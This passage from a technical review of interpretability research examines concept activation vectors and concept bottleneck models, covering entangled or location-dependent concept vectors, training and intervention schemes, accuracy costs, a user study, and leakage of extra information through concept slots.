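They also found that the CAVs for red, green and blue pointed away from each other, so "red" partly meant "not green and not blue". They think this is because the network has learned that these colours exclude each other, but some of it could come from the method. If each image has one of three equally common colours, and we subtract the overall mean activation from the mean for each colour, the three vectors must sum to zero. If they are also equally long, each pair is 120 degrees apart, whatever the network has learned.

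Photographs contain many associations of this kind. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped in a collection of celebrity portraits, because both often appear in pictures of men. Using the necktie vector to edit a portrait can therefore also add a moustache. The paper's method trains all the CAVs together and adds the penalty ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖², where each row of *C* is a CAV of length one and *I* is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. This made the vectors nearly perpendicular, and they still separated images with a concept from those without it almost as well as before. Too large a penalty, however, would produce perpendicular directions that mean nothing. Perpendicular vectors can also still be entangled in the sense defined above. If most men with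 beards in the photographs also wear ties, the activations for their portraits will extend along both vectors.

This kind of confusion can occur even when the classifier is accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. Across 148 concepts, the second probes recognised the true concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones, although they were trained without any examples of it. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. In a separate test, replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones reduced the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%. Part of this drop may be because the edited images looked unnatural,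 but the probes clearly depended a lot on the backgrounds.

Sometimes a concept and a class are associated only in the images chosen for the test. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network to classify skin lesions without ever showing it an artificial microscope mark. They then tested it on images in which the mark's correlation with melanoma, a skin cancer, ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. Two CAV-based scores were high at every correlation, although the network could not have learned to rely on the mark.

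An alternative method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the diagnosis at once. It assigned less than 1% of the variance to the mark in the last two layers. When several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most. This avoids many false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger concept.

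### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional network, an activation is a grid with a list of numbers at each position, so a CAV has separate weights for the left and right of the image. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if its dot product with the activation is larger for every image with the concept in one location than for every image with the concept in another.

They created such vectors deliberately by using example images with stripes only on the left or only on the right. To detect location, they measured the length of the CAV's part at each position, called its spatial norm. Suppose a layer has two positions with two numbers each, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are 1 and 0. The gradient on the right adds nothing to the sensitivity, whatever its value, so the vector means "stripes on the left" even if its label is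 "stripes".

This can be useful when location matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the same patterns on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. The scores showed that the network treated the same pattern differently depending on where it was. The same effect appeared in a transformer that classifies images, but it was weaker and the evidence is preliminary.

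A concept vector can also encode location by accident. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph. Giving each channel the same weight at every position made this much less common and raised accuracy from 83% to 85%. However, a vector with uniform weights is a poor choice for a concept defined by its location, such as dark corners.

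### Regular, irregular or absent: a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues tried their checks on a more realistic problem, modelled on earlier work by others. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and made CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. They also made CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which should not affect a diagnosis.

The classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images. Nicolson and colleagues then used images that doctors had labelled as lacking the relevant structure, which raised accuracy to 60–75%. But this changed what the vectors meant. Concepts with opposite meanings often became each other's closest match. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures".

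Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples caused this, and a simple example shows how they could. Suppose the first number in an activation represents whether blood vessels are visible and the second represents how regular they are. Images without vessels are at (0, 0), those with regular vessels at (1, ½) and those with irregular vessels at (1, −½). Subtracting the images without vessels from each of the other two groups gives (1, ½) and (1, −½), which are only 53 degrees apart because both largely mean "has vessels". Subtracting irregular from regular gives (0, 1), which means only "regular". *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a concept's representation depends on whether the concept is contrasted with its opposite or its absence, even when it is represented by a group of directions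 instead of a single vector.

The TCAV scores showed little sign of a problem. With either set of negative examples, many scores agreed across layers, and irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores. The CAVs for rulers and dark edges were 80–90% accurate and seemed to match their labels better, but their results were also largely inconclusive. Rulers appeared to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another, even though the classifiers in those layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

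### Other images, other explanations

The positive examples matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For 32 concepts common enough in both, the two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet classifiers could recognise these concepts well in either collection. The CAVs likely differ partly because the collections contain different scenes. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

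Different vectors can give similar TCAV scores, as those from FastCAV and the support vector machine did, but Ramaswamy and colleagues also found large differences in finished explanations. They fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts labelled in an image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used images from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used images from Pascal. They recommend test images that resemble the network's training data, but note that few suitable collections have concept labels.

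The choice of texts has a similar effect in language models. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, averaged activations over texts about each mathematical concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. These vectors reflected how closely related two concepts were, but not which one included the other, as "topological space" includes "metric space". Word statistics from the texts captured the closeness at least as well. The vector for "metric space" therefore seems to mean something like "a text on topics near metric spaces". The models did represent more than closeness, since a probe could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure. Vectors also captured this relation when they were made from questions about particular objects, with questions about non-instances subtracted.

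Another objection is that an explanation may use concepts the network can't recognise. "The network recognised a bathroom because it saw a toilet" is plausible only if the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a network's activations and found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. Median precision, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five main concepts used to explain "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

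Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a correct explanation can use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because several unreliable clues can together support a reliable conclusion. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Still, a concept that a network can barely detect is unlikely to explain much by itself.

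Even a correct explanation can contain too many concepts for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in images. They found 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8, but only 57% when it had 32. When the researchers used these answers to predict which of four classes the network had chosen, accuracy was about 64% with either list, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The recommended limit of 32 is therefore based more on preferences than on a sudden drop in performance.

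### What the checks can rule out

Nicolson and colleagues argue that CAVs are still worth using despite these problems, because users can test for each one and sometimes learn something about the network from it. They recommend making CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting spatial norms. The table lists two other checks.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
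|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | A concept that the layer does not represent in a linearly readable way | A vector for something that usually accompanies the concept |
| CAVs from several layers | A result that depends on the choice of layer | The same mistake in every layer |
| Similarity to related concepts | Unexpected overlap, or opposites that look alike | Overlap with a concept that nobody thought to include |
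| Spatial norms | A vector that depends on one part of the image | A wrong concept that can appear anywhere |
| A second set of example images | Dependence on associations found in only one set | Associations that both sets share |

None of these checks replaces an intervention, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. Moving an activation along an entangled CAV changes both concepts at once, so that intervention is not enough. A better test for the red triangles would be to change only the colour of the striped triangles in the images and measure whether the logit for "striped triangles" changes.

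## Concept bottleneck models: making the network answer through named concepts

Someone who uses a CAV searches a trained network for a concept it may never have learned. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes this search unnecessary because it learns the concepts during training. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" and "hooked beak", and then computes its answer from that list alone. A person can read the list, change an entry and see whether the answer changes.

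Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Similar systems for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

### An encoder and a predictor

The encoder *g* turns an input *x* into *k* numbers, one for each concept, and the predictor *f* turns these numbers into an answer:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The predictor receives only the concept values, not the input. To build a CBM from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to *k* neurons, one per concept, and train each neuron to match its concept.

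Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for black wings, 0.2 for hooked beak and 0.1 for red breast, and the predictor computes a weighted sum of these values for each of two species.

| | Black wings | Hooked beak | Red breast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Weights for species A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.2 |
| Weights for species B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.35 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.4 |

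The model answers B, though not by much. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives A 45%.

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and the task loss does the same for the answer. Suppose the bird is really an A with black wings, a hooked beak and no red breast. If each loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct value, the concept loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 1.82, nearly all of it from the beak, and the task loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80.

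Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these losses:

- **Independent training** fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, the predictor to the true concepts. In use, however, the predictor receives the encoder's imperfect predictions, which it never encountered in training.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs, so the predictor can learn to give less weight to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong.
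- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. In the example, the concepts account for 70% of the total when λ = 1 but only 2% when λ = 0.01.

As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training, in which the *k* neurons can represent anything. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

### Bird species and arthritic knees

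Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 examples built around knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The second was identifying 200 bird species in the 11,788 photographs of the CUB collection, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the typical error in the knee grade (the root mean square error) and the share of birds misidentified.

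| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore did not worsen predictions on knees, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between two and seven percentage points. On knees, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The CBMs also predicted the concepts better than linear probes applied to the ordinary network, getting about 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes.

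In another test, the researchers trained the models on images in which each species had its own type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds shuffled. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the CBMs 48–50%. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is. They don't expect every set of concepts to reduce errors in this way.

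### Changing an entry in the list

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one supplied by a person. In the example above, a birdwatcher sees that the beak is hooked and changes the value for that concept from 0.2 to 1. The score for A rises to 0.9 + 2 − 0.1 = 2.8, while B stays at 1.4 because its weight for hooked beaks is zero. The answer becomes A, with a probability of 80%.

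The same weights show how close the decision was. A beak value above 0.3 would have made A the answer. Changing red breast from 0.1 to 0 would not have been enough, since A would then score 1.3 and B 1.35.

For birds, the predictors in the sequential and joint models take raw scores instead of probabilities, so no number obviously means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's raw scores in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

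"Concept Bottleneck Models" simulated an expert by replacing the network's predicted concepts with their labelled values. On knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected but slightly worse results when none were, as we should expect from a predictor trained only on true concepts. Corrections also helped on bird photos, although it took several groups of attributes to make a large difference. These gains are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. Corrections can also make answers worse when the network's value for a concept carries information beyond the label.

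An intervention changes a value inside the model, so it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the answer in the real world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two usually occur together, correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its arthritis grade. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that a person can use interventions to give hints as well as corrections. A radiologist who already knows about a bone spur could enter it before the model processes the X-ray.

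### Letting more information through

A strict bottleneck loses any useful information that its concepts don't express, and several variants try to recover it. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For concept *i*, the network computes one vector for "present", *v*ᵢ⁺, and one for "absent", *v*ᵢ⁻, and passes on the mixture

*p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ⁻

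where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept. Setting hooked beak to 1 passes on only the "present" vector. Because both vectors depend on the photograph, they can carry details that the number 0.2 can't. The extra capacity usually raises accuracy, but Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, point out that these models need additional training measures before interventions work well. A common one is to correct a random quarter of the concepts during training, so that the predictor learns to use corrections.

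Residual bottlenecks keep one number per concept but add a side channel of unnamed numbers, *r*, so the answer becomes *f*(*c*, *r*). This makes interventions less reliable, because when a person corrects the number for the beak, *r* may still contain the network's original evidence about the beak.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to solve this by updating the side channel after each correction. They model the raw scores of the concepts and the side channel as jointly normally distributed. With a single concept and a single side-channel number, correcting the concept's score from μ to *z* shifts the expected side-channel score by

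(covariance of the two scores / variance of the concept's score) × (*z* − μ)

For example, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept's score from −1.4 to 2 adds 1.7 to the side channel's score. Training also includes a loss for wrong answers given after all the concepts have been corrected.

On a version of the bird task with only 22 of the 112 attributes, their model identified 68.2% of the birds before any corrections. A hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 and has no side channel, identified 47.9%. The additional loss mattered most when the side channel was large. Without it, when the side channel had 500 unnamed numbers, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy. With the loss, corrections helped about as much as they did with 20 unnamed numbers.

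### Avoiding the cost of concept labels

Post-hoc bottlenecks reduce the work of labelling every training example with every concept, because each concept needs only its own set of example images. They start from a trained, frozen network. The user computes a CAV for each concept, takes the activation's position along each CAV as the concept's value, and trains a simple classifier on these values. The user can also edit the classifier's weights to change the model's behaviour on every input, whereas a concept intervention affects one input at a time. However, any faults in the CAVs carry over to the concept values, and Galliamov and colleagues note that post-hoc models typically need a side channel to be competitive. In the hybrid version, a second predictor reads the original activation and adds its output to the concept-based score.

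Label-free bottlenecks use a language model such as GPT-3 to choose the concepts. The user gives it the names of the classes and asks for features that describe them. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which places pictures and matching texts close together in one space, then measures how similar each picture is to each phrase. The encoder learns to reproduce these similarities, so nobody has to label the concepts in each picture. The slot for *hooked beak* therefore estimates how similar the picture is to that phrase according to CLIP, which doesn't always match whether the bird has a hooked beak.

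Several of these models have a more basic problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that when the encoder and the predictor are both linear, they combine into a single linear classifier. If *C* is the encoder's matrix and *F* the predictor's, the class scores are *FCh* = (*FC*)*h*, where *h* is the activation of the underlying network. Suppose *h* consists of two numbers and the best score for a class is 3*h*₁ + *h*₂. If the concept "furry" is *h*₁ + *h*₂ and the concept "wet" is *h*₁ − *h*₂, the predictor can obtain this score with weights of 2 and 1. It could do the same with any two concepts that are not multiples of each other, whatever their names.

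Tapli and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Roman law. Linear bottlenecks still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They call the concept layer redundant and say that the model bypasses it. Saying the model bypasses the layer goes a little too far, since the model still computes its answer from the concept values, and changing them changes the answer. But the layer places almost no restriction on what the model can compute, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are relevant.

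They fix this by putting a ReLU inside the encoder so that the two parts no longer combine into one matrix. Accuracy was then about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. This makes accuracy a useful test of the concept set as a whole. It still doesn't show whether an individual slot has the right name, because swapping two names after training would leave accuracy unchanged.

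Another approach is to discover the concepts first and name them last. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with an unrestricted "teacher" classifier and a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they add the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference between the bottleneck's outputs and the teacher's. They then train the predictor to work with the first feature alone, the first two, and so on, so it can stop early on easy inputs. They report accuracy close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many concepts as other annotation-free bottlenecks. A person can realistically check every name because only a few dozen features are left.

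### Bottlenecks for text

The same design works for text and for text combined with images. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) joins CLIP's vectors for a news photograph and an article's abstract, and predicts 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance", from the result. The concepts came from the language model Claude, and their labels came from similarity scores. The predictor learns a curve for each concept and class instead of a single weight, so a concept can stop adding to the score above a certain level. The curves are more flexible than weights, but a user must inspect a graph instead of one number.

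A model that writes text needs far more concepts than a model that sorts articles. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the model rebuilds its internal state before each prediction as a sum, *h* = *k* + *u* + ε. Here *k* comes from concepts with training labels, *u* comes from concepts that the model discovered, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from every concept and the remainder. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered ones.

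Steerling-8B's predictions, as described, can also depend on the remainder or on a discovered concept that nobody has named correctly, so Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes too far when it says this design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model learned from 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. This is encouraging, but measuring how much the concept layer reduces performance would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model without that layer, trained on the same data.

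### The cost in accuracy

The next table compares bottlenecks with unrestricted models in studies from 2026. Each range covers the bottlenecks in one study and excludes results that use the extra penalty Galliamov and colleagues propose. AwA2 contains photographs of animals in 50 classes, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Task | Unrestricted model | Bottlenecks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
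| CUB, 200 bird species | 91.9% | 63.9–76.1% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 68.6% | 69.6–71.8% | Marcou and colleagues |
| CUB, 15 bird species | 91.3% | 66.2–79.3% | Moreau and colleagues |
| AwA2 | 89.3% | 83.6–88.4% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| AwA2 | 92.9% | 91.9–92.8% | Marcou and colleagues |
| ImageNet subset, older image encoder | 91.3% | 85.6–90.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
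| ImageNet subset, newer image encoder | 96.6% | 93.6–96.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
| Places365, older image encoder | 47.3% | 35.4% | Tapli and colleagues |
| News articles, four topics | 98.5% | 97.3–98.3% | Moreau and colleagues |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other because their unrestricted models differ by 23 percentage points, while their bottlenecks perform fairly similarly. Whether a bottleneck appears to reduce accuracy on this task therefore depends mainly on how good the unrestricted model is. Bottlenecks score at least 12 points below a strong unrestricted model on birds, where species differ in many small ways. They lose very little accuracy on four clearly different news topics.

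Better training can reduce the gap. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the amount of information that the concept layer holds about the image. On birds, the penalty raised the accuracy of every bottleneck they tried, by up to five points, though the best reached only 77.8%. On AwA2, it made some bottlenecks slightly worse. The choice of image encoder can matter more, as the two ImageNet rows show.

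### Whether the concepts help people decide

A slightly less accurate bottleneck could still be worth using if people make better decisions with it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two online studies with 705 participants. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" that are partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as a striped chest.

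The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items, so a participant who always followed it would have been 80% accurate.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
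| Answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone. The full comparison therefore gives little evidence that showing people concepts helps more than showing them only the model's answer. People shown concepts were at most three points more accurate than the model by itself.

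Some results were more favourable. When the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. They were also more accurate on pictures where they changed a concept (88%) than on those where they didn't (79%). For emails, changing concepts did not improve accuracy.

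About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows in that condition to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone (*p* = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is no longer fully randomised, since people who experiment with the concepts may be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

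Active users were also slightly less likely than people who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Both tasks had two possible answers, and the researchers chose sparrow pictures in which every concept was clearly visible. A model with 200 species and 112 attributes would be much harder to use.

### What the architecture guarantees

In a strict CBM, the answer depends only on the concept values, so two photographs with identical values must receive the same answer. Anyone who knows the predictor can calculate exactly how changing one value will affect the answer. If the bottleneck also contains vectors or a side channel, the answer can depend on those too, so the displayed concept values may not determine it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a linear classifier to identify species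 from the displayed values of a concept embedding model. The classifier correctly identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself.

The architecture does not guarantee that each slot represents the concept it is named after. High concept accuracy is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the usual CUB labels are the same for every photograph of a species. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", even in a picture that shows only its head. An encoder that recognised the species could predict all 112 attributes perfectly without detecting any of them. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so the 97% concept accuracy of the original CBMs must come partly from recognising the species.

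To find out which part of a bird each concept value depends on, researchers built a model that computes each value from a single small patch of the image. When they trained it on labels shared by all photographs of a species, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings or tail. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but the patch was still rarely in the right place for tails (8%) and legs (4%).

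Blurring the relevant body part in photographs lowered a concept embedding model's value for the concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the drop from blurring a random area. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

A slot of this kind also changes what an intervention means. In the earlier example, species A has a weight of 2 for "hooked beak". If that slot had responded to the bird's head pattern during training, the weight would reflect how well the head pattern identifies A. A birdwatcher who saw a hooked beak and entered 1 would then be giving the predictor false evidence about the head.

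## Leakage: extra information in concept slots, and corrections that make answers worse

A slot in a concept bottleneck model can detect the right concept and still carry information about other things. Researchers call this leakage. They define it using mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the average amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. It is zero if *A* and *B* are unrelated, and one bit if *A* settles a yes-or-no question about *B* whose two answers were equally likely.

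Let *C*ᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the value in its slot and *Y* the correct answer. Inter-concept leakage means the slot carries more information about another concept than the true label does, *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ). Task leakage means it carries more information about the answer than the true label does, *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*). Both definitions compare the slot with the true label because the true label can itself carry some of this information. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, a slot that holds only the true label for wings also carries information about tails.

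### A message in the decimals

Suppose bird species A and B are equally common and both have black wings, but only B has a hooked beak. The true label for black wings is 1 for every bird, so it carries no information about the species or the beak. The encoder outputs 0.90 in the black-wings slot for every A and 0.95 for every B. Both values round to the correct label, but the exact value also identifies the species and the beak, so the slot leaks one bit about each.

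A predictor can easily use the difference between 0.90 for species A and 0.95 for species B. If it computes 100 × (*ĉ* − 0.925), the result is −2.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which gives the correct species a probability of 92%. A person reading the list would see black wings at 0.90 or 0.95 and probably ignore the difference. Joint training encourages this leakage because moving a slot from 0.90 to 0.95 hardly changes the concept loss but can greatly reduce the task loss.

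### Slots that beat the true labels

The first clear evidence of leakage came soon after Koh and colleagues introduced the design. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays using only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, while the jointly trained model's was between 0.44 and 0.50. The jointly trained model's error was only slightly lower, at 0.42, when it used all ten concepts, so the single slot must have carried much more information than its concept.

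Margeloiu and colleagues suggested independent training as the remedy, because the predictor then learns only from true concepts. The errors of their independent models were close to the oracle's, but for three concepts they were 0.04 to 0.05 lower, which suggests that a little extra information still leaked.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value for both was always "no". After that, they trained a predictor to decide from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right only 50%.

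The encoder had nothing to detect, but its exact outputs still varied with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" slot had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differ most. That position alone can distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time.

Meaningless concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and treated each one as a concept, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. They then predicted whether a digit was even, using only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

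| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The two columns differ because of the decimals, and rounding would remove the difference. But accuracy from yes-or-no values also rises, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions describe an image fairly well. This rise is not leakage under the definitions above, since the true labels of the random concepts carry the same information. These concepts allow high accuracy without being relevant, like the random strings Tapli and colleagues used.

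Two other remedies also failed. In an artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* were positive, and the concepts covered only the signs of *x* and *y*. Predictions based on these two signs alone can be right at most 75% of the time, because the answer depends on *z* whenever the signs differ. The jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time, and both of its slots carried information about *z*. Adding an unnamed third slot did not reliably confine the information about *z* to that slot, and the named slots still leaked.

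The other remedy was to make the slots uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the slots for other concepts, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, *x*² is uncorrelated with *x* even though *x* determines it.

### Measuring leakage and penalising it

To compare models, Moreau and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that divides a slot's excess information by the total uncertainty about the answer, *H*(*Y*):

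task leakage of slot *i* = max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] / *H*(*Y*))

In the example of the two species, this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Moreau and colleagues' news classifier showed leakage early in training. Its slot for "athletic performance" had clearly different values for articles about technology, music and food, although athletics has little to do with any of them. They add a penalty to the training loss, the square of the difference in the formula divided by *H*(*Y*). Later in training, the values for the three topics nearly overlapped. On average, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

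They then replaced predicted concepts with their labelled values, one after another, in four kinds of model. The third kind in the table has a side channel only during training.

| Model | Accuracy | Task leakage | Accuracy as corrections accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | Rises, levels off, then falls slightly |
| Label-free bottleneck | 98.1% | 0.388 | Hardly changes |
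| Temporary side channel | 98.3% | 0.377 | Falls |
| Leakage penalty and curved predictor | 97.7% | 0.005 | Rises |

The model with the least leakage benefited most reliably from corrections. But the label-free model and the one with a temporary side channel leaked about equally and responded differently, so the leakage score alone does not predict how corrections will affect a model. The penalty worked less well on bird photographs. With a larger image encoder, the penalised model had more task leakage than the independent one (0.045 against 0.025), although it was 13 percentage points more accurate.

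A measure computed one slot at a time can also miss information that slots carry together. Suppose the first slot is 0 or 1 at random, and the second matches it for species A and differs from it for species B. Neither slot alone carries any information about the species, so both have zero task leakage, even though the two together always identify it.

Galliamov and colleagues use a penalty to limit how much information about the image the concept layer holds. They measured leakage with a score for impurities within individual slots. For a jointly trained bird model, the penalty reduced this score from 4.7 to 2.0. When they removed the more useful half of the concepts, the score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it, so missing concepts affected leakage far more than the penalty did. It is unclear why the penalty works, because the penalised models sometimes kept more information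 about the image than the ordinary ones.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. They argue that correcting a leaky slot can disturb information the predictor uses, that the displayed concepts no longer account for the answer, and that the extra information may include accidental associations that don't hold in new data.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A list is incomplete if *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0, which means that the input *X* contains information about the answer *Y* that the true concepts *C* lack, like the sign of *z* in the artificial task. A model that passes on only the true concepts cannot use this information, however well it is trained. Its designer has to find the missing concepts, accept lower accuracy or let other information through. This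 part of the argument seems clearly right.

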